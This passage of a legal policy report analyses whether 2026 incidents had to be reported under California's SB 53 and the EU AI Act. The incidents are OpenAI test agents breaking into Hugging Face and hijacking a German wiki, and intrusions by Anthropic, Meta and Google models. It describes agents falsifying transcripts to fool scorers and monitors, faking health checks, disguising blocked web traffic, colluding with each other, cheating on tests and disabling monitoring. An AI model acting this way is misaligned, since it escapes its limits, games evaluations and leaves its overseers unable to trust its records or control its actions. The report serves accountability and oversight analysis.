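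Commission officials have taken a position between the two. One told Euronews (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act is enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, citing Hugging Face as an example. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the report, also includes an opposing view from Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has entered service.

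When an event stays inside the developer's computers, Küsters has the better argument, and the Commission's policy is consistent with it in practice. An escape is a closer case. Breaking into another company's servers is hard to describe as research, and it would be strange if the Act covered a customer's misuse of a released model but not an attack by a more capable unreleased one. Still, Article 2(8) turns on whether the model was on the market or in service, which is a different test from "impact on the EU market". A court could side with Scannell. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in, but this does not settle the legal question, because a company may report out of caution.

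The state laws have no comparable gap because they also cover unreleased models. If an unreleased model sabotages its developer's monitoring, the developer may have to report the incident in California even when the EU cannot require a report.

### The AI Office's powers and fines

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. It can demand documents and information, run its own evaluation of a model and require a provider to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. No state office has comparable powers under the three state laws.

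According to Mätzler, the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the law. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after the office had found their voluntary documents insufficient.

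The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €40 billion in turnover, that is €1.2 billion, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that interprets a vague definition carefully and plausibly has some protection. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine, which gives providers another reason to sign.

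A provider can also be fined for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. This matters when a company classifies incidents narrowly, because the AI Office can ask about events the company chose not to report. Such questions are easier to answer for signatories, who promise to keep the information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years and to track the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the office on request. These records could well include a memo explaining why an event did not qualify.

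## The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. California officials said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. They were right about three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident, but it is much less clear that they were right about the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer.

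### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, through one particular flaw. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

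The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

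Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test was scored.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
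| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests after a security repair |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of Hugging Face servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

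Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

OpenAI has software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on this test. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Without that alert, the agents had time to attack OpenAI's own computers after Hugging Face shut them out, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

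### What California officials said

OpenAI and Cal OES were both on the agenda for a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees on 10 August (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity*, 2026). Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53 (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local, Pho's publication, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

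That is a fair description of the law, but it doesn't address deception. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its finding that agents had falsified records of their own activity. Mission Local published the spokesperson's statement two weeks after METR's report, but the statement treats the event as a cybersecurity incident and does not mention the falsified records.

The press had reached the same conclusion as Snow within days of OpenAI's disclosure. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described SB 53 as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, a description that omits the deception category.

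Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, was less sure that the law was working. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing, and also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the law's reporting thresholds when it passed. Neither remark accuses OpenAI of breaking the law, but Bauer-Kahan could not tell whether developers had nothing to report or were ignoring their duty to report.

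### Theft of weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control

The first kind of critical safety incident, unauthorised access to model weights, counts only if someone is hurt. OpenAI does not describe any theft of weights, although the agents reached cloud credentials on its research cluster. Even if the agents had copied a model, the break-in would not have qualified, because no account of it mentions an injury.

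The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct resembles one of the routes to catastrophe in the definition, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the definition also makes scale part of the risk, so the risk hasn't materialised until the harm reaches the law's catastrophic threshold. OpenAI reports that the agents took limited private data and a range of credentials, which is serious for Hugging Face but far below that threshold.

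The third kind is loss of control, which describes the event well in ordinary language. No human told the agents to attack another company, and OpenAI did not know for days that they had. But the law again requires death or bodily injury. The wider July 2025 version of the bill would probably have required a report, because Hugging Face spent money containing and investigating the intrusion.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

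For the fourth kind, which requires no harm, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring.

The agents used deceptive techniques. METR reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which record each command an agent ran and what the computer returned. At least 96 of them, roughly 7%, contained falsified entries. Agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and they shared the method on their message board. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

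All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests like this one, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have.

It is harder to say whether the agents used these techniques against OpenAI. When agents gave a reason for tampering with transcripts, it was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. They had found a shortcut to the flags and expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, but OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. OpenAI could therefore argue that scoring a test is different from monitoring, and that the agents could not have subverted a transcript check that did not exist.

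This defence has two weaknesses. First, the false entries went into OpenAI's real transcripts, which its staff and METR later needed to establish what had happened. Second, METR found that agents frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks that did exist, including by faking health checks on OpenAI's infrastructure. These security checks are much easier to describe as controls or monitoring. However, METR judged the attempts short-sighted because the agents were mostly trying to get past whatever was blocking their next step.

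The models' clearest attempts to mislead people don't help the case for a report under SB 53, because deceiving another company does not count under that law. For example, one agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking title.

These arguments are an analysis of the statute's wording. Neither Mission Local nor KQED discusses whether fooling a scorer counts as deceiving a developer, or quotes OpenAI or Cal OES on that question. The evidence of evading security checks seems enough to argue that this part of the definition is met, though a court might want proof that agents carried out such deception and didn't only consider it.

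### Was the test "designed to elicit" deception?

Even if the agents deceived OpenAI, the law exempts deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The event took place during an evaluation, so whether the exemption applies depends largely on whether that evaluation was designed to elicit deception.

KQED reads the exemption broadly, saying SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, and doesn't mention what the evaluation has to be designed for.

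This reading has some merit, though the arguments for it here are this report's, not KQED's. OpenAI had removed safeguards because it wanted to see dangerous behaviour, and hacking often involves deceit. If developers had to report every alarming test result, they might run fewer alarming tests. METR also found that the design of ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and an impossible task leads agents to look for ways to cheat.

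On the narrower reading of the exemption, "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, because the sentence has just described that behaviour. ExploitGym was built to measure models' cyber capabilities instead, according to OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, and the impossible tasks were an accident. METR also understood that OpenAI had not built the research model to display dangerous tendencies, though researchers sometimes build models for that purpose.

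At least one publication read the exemption this way when the governor signed the bill. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* said a developer would have to disclose, for example, catching an AI system lying about its safety controls "during routine testing". A trade publication carries little weight in court, but its example shows that this reading predates the break-in.

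The narrower reading fits the text better. If every evaluation were exempt, the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would be redundant. So the exemption probably does not cover ExploitGym, and OpenAI would need another reason not to report.

### Did the deception show a materially increased risk?

The condition that the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" gives Cal OES and OpenAI their best argument.

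Some people regard the whole incident as evidence of greater danger. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence by one of the independent investigators, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

But the statute's test concerns the deception, and these observers were alarmed mostly by the hacking and the cooperation between agents. An agent that changes its transcript to read "SPOOFTEST" has not made a catastrophe more likely. A safety team that looked only at the falsified entries could reasonably decide that they were too trivial to report.

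A team that looked at the technique could reach the opposite conclusion. After setting it up, an agent could run any command while the transcript showed something harmless. Nearly a hundred agents reproduced it within days. A developer that cannot trust its records of a model's actions will find it harder to stop the model from doing something much worse, and evading the developer's control is a listed route to catastrophe. However, the agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception, and METR saw no sign that any of them erased earlier entries.

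Both conclusions are defensible. This is again this report's own analysis, since Cal OES has not explained its view of the condition. The question would not have come up under the July 2025 version of the bill, which did not include the condition.

### Why California apparently received no report

Snow's remark implies that OpenAI filed no report under SB 53, although this is hard to confirm because reports are confidential. The law may not have covered the event, or either OpenAI or Cal OES may have read the law narrowly.

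For the break-in itself, the law is a sufficient explanation. Even on the broadest reading of SB 53, an attack on another company is not a critical safety incident when nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, seems to accept this. He told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident, but he did not claim that SB 53 did.

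On the falsified records, the evidence points more to the agency than to the company. Cal OES publicly declared the event below the threshold before METR's findings were available, and it did not revisit the question in its later statement. The agency may have read the fourth category narrowly, or officials may have thought only about the hack and never considered deception.

There is no comparable evidence about OpenAI's reasoning. The company did not respond to KQED's questions, and its public statements on the incident do not explain how it classified the event under SB 53. But OpenAI did not act as if it were trying to hide the incident from governments. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, and the company disclosed its role the day after discovering it. It also gave METR more data than they had first agreed on.

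OpenAI limited what METR could investigate. The company set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the later attack on its own computers, and it also excluded its internal response. So METR could not examine who at OpenAI knew what, or when, which an official would need to know to decide whether the company had missed a deadline.

The dates make the agency's early answer more awkward. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, when it connected its agents to the break-in, any report was due by 4 August. But if it learned about the falsified records from the investigation by METR, whose team arrived on 29 July, the deadline for reporting them would have been 13 August at the earliest, three days after Snow told the Assembly that no report was required.

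Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. These signs probably did not start the reporting clock, though one could argue that they did. An agent that leaves messages where it shouldn't, or reaches the internet without permission, has broken a rule, but this alone does not meet any of the four definitions.

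Snow's remark does not bind a court or the attorney general, who enforces the reporting duty, but it could influence other developers. A company whose model falsifies its logs during a hacking test can now point out that Cal OES saw no need for a report in a similar case.

### The European Commission's response

Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents. A Commission official said that the companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. If that applies to OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI must have notified the Commission within about a day of discovering that role, well within the Code of Practice's deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach.

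The official expected more information from both companies and left open whether the Commission would follow up formally. The Commission could receive early notice and ask questions while it was still disputed whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Cal OES, by contrast, had publicly treated the matter as outside its reporting rule.

### The subpoena and lawsuit in California

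State attorneys general also acted without waiting for incident reports. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that his subpoena covered a series of incidents, not just the break-in. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over evidence whether or not it has filed an incident report, so Bonta could investigate despite the silence at Cal OES.

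On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He is asking a judge to make the company change those practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

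The main legal theory in Boone's account is public nuisance, which under state law covers conduct that endangers the public. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety and security promises were deceptive. California's attorneys general usually bring such claims under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, though Boone does not name the statutes. Boone mentions no claim that OpenAI failed to report a critical safety incident under SB 53.

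The complaint makes no claim under SB 53, even though it describes conduct very close to the fourth category. It accuses OpenAI of developing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". An SB 53 claim would have been unattractive even if Bonta thought it valid, because the fine would be small, the state would have to prove materially increased catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's lawyers would quote Snow. The absence of such a claim is weak evidence that Bonta agrees with Cal OES.

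The complaint also raises an event that might fit the definition better than the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta notes that in early October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Agents doing ordinary work are not in any evaluation, so the exemption would not apply. A duty to report would then depend on whether the agents had used deception that materially increased the risk. Boone does not say whether OpenAI told Cal OES about this.

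OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had made public. Those reports gave Californians far more detail than a confidential filing with Cal OES would have. But OpenAI chose when to publish them and what METR could examine, and SB 53 did not clearly require it to tell the state anything.

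## The German wiki takeover and the test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

In spring 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German website and used it to help one another cheat on tests. The public learned of it only in September, from outside researchers. OpenAI then said it had treated the episode as a research matter, not a security incident. Of the 2026 cases, this one comes closest to showing how a company's choice of category can delay disclosure.

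### What the agents did on the wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents then added roughly 17,000 posts there and about 1,000 on other sites. They used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher".

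The agents were working on timed tasks that required looking things up on the web. They used the wiki to pass answers and links between groups, and some tried to work out how the test generated its questions so they could predict the next one. They also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions, including one that made a blocked web request look like traffic to a legitimate address on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

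Most of the dates below come from the researchers' report, which Willison summarises.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them |
| 16 June | Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network start reading the wiki |
| 22 June | The agents stop posting |
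| 1–2 July | The agents make a last burst of edits |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the messages |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters publish |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the episode |

### When OpenAI knew

Somebody at OpenAI very probably knew about the agents by 22 June and shut them down. The visits on 21 June are the best evidence for this. The visitors browsed the way a person would, and the agents stopped posting the next day.

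It is less clear how widely this was known inside the company. In a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki weeks before September and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Engineers may have stopped the agents in June and told senior officials later. This is a guess, but it would fit both the logs and the sources' account.

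OpenAI's first response avoided the question of whether it already knew about the wiki. Before publication, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company could not meaningfully respond to a report it had not been able to review. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company's statement the next day did not say when it had found out either. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask why it had not disclosed such incidents and when it had learned that its agents might be using other sites too.

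The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits outside researchers, not OpenAI, with finding the takeover. The researchers were the first to make it public, but given the June visits, they were probably not the first to notice it.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI gave its reasons in a post on X on 5 September, which SiliconANGLE quotes. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote, adding that it communicates such findings in research publications. Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI compared the wiki takeover to misbehaviour it had already described in research on its internal coding agents and in its safety notes for GPT-5.6.

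The company said it had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, and so disclosed it within a day, because it compromised the security of two companies. The speed of disclosure therefore depended largely on how the company classified the incident, since a security team works to deadlines, while a research finding can wait until somebody writes it up.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts OpenAI's distinction as real, but neither California's SB 53 nor the AI Act uses it. Deception of a developer by its model is a standard topic of misalignment research, and it can also be a critical safety incident under SB 53.

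Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like the wiki. He is probably right, but the deception category makes this less clear. The Azure trick used deception to get around a real restriction on the agents' internet access. In that respect it fits the Californian definition better than the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case, which were meant for a scorer that did not read them. The tasks also tested web research, so the exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception would probably not apply.

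The difficulty is again whether the incident "materially increased catastrophic risk". The name of one of the agents' pages suggests a task about construction wages, and cheating on such a task does not noticeably increase the risk of a catastrophe. As with the falsified transcripts, the answer depends on whether one judges how the agents used the trick or what it could be used for. If the wiki takeover did meet the definition, and OpenAI discovered it on 21 June, a report to Cal OES was due by 6 July.

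### What the explanation shows about motive

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's explanation is sincere. The company had published other examples of misalignment before anyone forced it to. It also quickly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which was much more damaging and which a company trying to hide its worst failures would have hidden first.

However, Hugging Face had already publicly reported a break-in, so OpenAI ran a high risk of exposure if it stayed silent. The only outsider known to have noticed the wiki activity at the time was a moderator deleting what looked like spam. OpenAI's conduct therefore also fits the less flattering explanation that it discloses quickly when somebody else is likely to find out and waits when nobody is. Two incidents are too few to tell which explanation is right.

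Reuters' reporting supports the less flattering one. Four people told the agency that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at this kind of activity and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The sources are anonymous and the denial is specific, so this point remains unresolved.

Two members of the House of Representatives, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Their letter is dated 10 August, seven weeks after the visits to the wiki (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Nolan reports that Ryan later said they had asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases and that the company had refused to answer. A habit of saving misalignment for research papers would explain why OpenAI announced nothing in June, but not why it left a direct question unanswered in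 August. OpenAI may have had other reasons for caution, since several state attorneys general were already demanding information.

None of this shows that OpenAI read the legal definitions narrowly to exclude the wiki takeover. Somebody at the company would have had to compare the event with the definition of a serious incident or a critical safety incident and choose a reading that excluded it. Neither OpenAI's statement nor Reuters' sources describe such a decision. Because the matter had gone to researchers, nobody may have asked the legal question. In either case, an authority waiting for a report would not receive one.

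The explanation is also of limited value because OpenAI gave it only after the story was out, when it had an obvious interest in an innocent account. A memo from June describing the wiki as a research matter would be much better evidence of what the company thought at the time.

### Did OpenAI report the wiki to the European Commission?

Accounts of this differ. On Monday 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, wrote that the report concerned the wiki and that Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Nolan wrote the same but linked to The Next Web's coverage, so this is not independent confirmation.

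Two other accounts from that day are less definite about which incident OpenAI reported. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) mentions only "an incident report" from OpenAI. The Spanish news agency EFE, in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), wrote that the Commission confirmed receiving a report after the revelations about the wiki, but did not say what the report covered.

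Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* contradicted The Next Web, stating that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but had not reported the wiki. If so, Regnier may have answered a question about the wiki by referring to the Hugging Face report, which the Commission already had.

Euractiv's version seems somewhat more likely, because it is later and treats each incident separately. But Reuters may have had a clearer answer from Regnier than the other agencies did, and only the Commission or OpenAI can confirm which version is correct. The claim that OpenAI filed a report on the wiki is therefore weak evidence of good conduct.

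Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, assumed that the report existed and asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Even if it had, OpenAI would only have been doing what the law required, which is not forum shopping. The AI Act can require a report and allows large fines, while a letter from two members of Congress creates no duty to reply.

Regnier said on 7 September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that on 11 September Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the Commission's power to recall models. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

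### How long was the delay?

The date of any report on the wiki takeover is not publicly known, so nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission can measure the delay exactly. Outsiders can still work out how long it could have been.

The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to property and certain other harms within 15 days. If OpenAI became aware of its agents' role on 21 June, its report was due by 26 June if the takeover counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, or by 6 July if it caused one of the harms with a 15-day limit. A report filed on 7 September, the latest date consistent with The Next Web's account, would have come 78 days after 21 June.

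OpenAI fares better if only senior officials' knowledge counts as awareness. Reuters' sources said only that officials had known for "weeks". If the officials learned of the episode two weeks before the story, the 15-day limit would have expired on 5 September, the day OpenAI acknowledged it. But the Code's limit runs from when the company becomes aware, and ignoring what was known by the staff who apparently stopped the agents would be generous to OpenAI.

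Seventy-eight days would be very hard to defend as "without undue delay", the standard in Article 55. OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face seems to have taken about a day. The company might have needed longer to understand 17,000 posts, but a first report can be incomplete.

All this matters only if the takeover was a serious incident, and it probably was not. The Next Web notes that the agents stole nothing and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. The moderator had to clean up the site, but it is hard to call that serious harm to property. The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents also tampered with the website itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that this amounted to a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. Even if he is right, an attempt is closer to a near miss than to a serious breach.

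The exemption for testing before release is another obstacle. The Next Web points out that neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said publicly whether it covers the agents on the wiki. OpenAI's long delay may therefore not have broken any deadline.

### RubyGems

A week after the wiki story, independent researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Euractiv reports that the agents allegedly tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts.

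A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since the Hugging Face incident, the only one it clearly reported, was also the most serious.

That is a reasonable inference, but the pattern would look the same if OpenAI were reading the definition correctly. If the agents only fetched public information, there was nothing to report. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the event was a near miss, which the Code does not require a company to report on its own. The inference would be much stronger if OpenAI had failed to report an incident in which its agents clearly did serious damage.

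### Intrusions during tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke into other organisations' systems, and the company disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that Anthropic had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

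Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions. CNN covered Meta's in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that Google's model had entered three companies' systems.

The table compares these cases with OpenAI's two less serious ones. Where only the disclosure date is known, the table gives it as the latest possible date for both the event and its discovery.

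| Incident | Event (2026) | Developer knew | Public | Who brought it to light | Authority told | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, German wiki | May to July | Probably by 21 June | 4 September | Outside researchers | European Commission, but accounts conflict | Probably not |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | By September | 11 September | Outside researchers | No formal report to the AI Office | Probably not |
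| Anthropic, four intrusions | First ones by 30 July | First ones by 30 July | 30 July to 9 September | Anthropic | European Commission, about the July cases | EU disputed, California probably not |
| Meta, one company | By August | By August | August | Confirmed by Meta | Not established | EU disputed, California probably not |
| Google, three companies | By September | By September | September | Confirmed by Google | Not established | EU disputed, California probably not |

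In California, deception is the only category that these intrusions might meet, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, and the duty to report depends on that finding. METR's visit to OpenAI shows why an outside check is useful, because its investigators found falsified records that OpenAI's first statement had not mentioned.

In the EU, a company testing a model already on the market has a weaker claim to the exemption for pre-release testing. The malicious package is also a good example of a test with effects outside the laboratory, because anyone using the repository might have downloaded it.

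The Commission took an interest in Anthropic's cases even though the law was uncertain. Anthropic had already given it advance notice of the July cases. According to Euronews, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, the AI Office's later requests for information concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews did not list the wiki among those incidents, which suggests that the AI Office prioritised intrusions with an identifiable victim.

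### Do the disclosures count against concealment?

Anthropic disclosed more than the law clearly required, which shows that developers do not always hide what they can. It published four embarrassing incidents, described its own models as reckless and informed the Commission in advance, although it had a reasonable argument that no law required any of this.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears, though, because all of these intrusions affected outsiders. The organisations whose systems the models entered could have found traces in their own logs, and the malicious package was in a public repository. Anthropic's first disclosure also came nine days after OpenAI's, when journalists and officials were already looking for similar cases. By then, admitting an incident did a company less harm than it would have a month earlier, and a company that hid one was more likely to be caught.

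Meta's and Google's confirmations are even weaker evidence, because a company that confirms an incident may be responding to a journalist who already has the story rather than choosing to reveal it.

The best evidence of openness would be a company disclosing a purely internal incident that no outsider could have noticed. OpenAI did this at least once, when it reported in October that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. It had also released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour on 16 September, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. These disclosures came after the wiki scandal, so they may be better evidence that public pressure works than that OpenAI would have been open without it.

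Publishing an account, even a frank one, is also different from reporting to an authority, and the AI Office still had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

### Incidents that nobody can count

Every case in the table became public, so the table cannot show how many incidents companies have kept hidden or what share they disclose.

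Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by 10 September, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. This gives a rough idea of how much went undisclosed, because volunteers should have kept finding cases that were already public if companies had been announcing most activity of this kind.

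This comparison somewhat overstates the problem. The volunteers were looking for new sites and had no reason to report old ones. Most of their finds consist of a few posts, much of the evidence lacks independent confirmation, and they have not linked most of the sites to any company.

The volunteers could also only search the public web. The researchers rebuilt the wiki's deleted pages from its edit history, but an agent that misbehaves on its developer's own computers leaves nothing for them to find. In his letter, Senator Blumenthal quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. He asks OpenAI for a complete list of incidents in which its agents escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

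## Complying with state law through a federal standard

None of the developers in the 2026 incidents could have avoided a state report by following a lighter federal rule, because no state appears to have accepted one. But the deemed-compliance clauses in all three state laws allow states to accept one, and if forum shopping becomes a real problem under these laws, it will probably start with those clauses.

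### How California's clause works

California's clause is in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. The process starts when Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Cal OES can decline to designate a document that meets both conditions.

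A developer that intends to use the designated federal standard declares this to Cal OES. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rule "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. If the developer follows the federal standard for one incident and ignores it for the next, the clause protects it only for the first.

A developer that chooses to comply through the designated federal standard breaks California law if it breaks that standard, so the federal route can be riskier than the ordinary one. For example, if the standard requires a report within 24 hours and the developer files after 48, it has violated California law, even though California's own rule would have allowed 15 days.

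The arrangement lasts until the developer revokes its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation. Cal OES must do so if the federal document stops meeting the conditions, for example because a federal agency has lengthened the deadline.

The clause covers only incident reports and the 24-hour emergency alert. A large frontier developer would still have to send Cal OES its regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, because that duty is in a different section of the law.

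### How a weak standard could qualify

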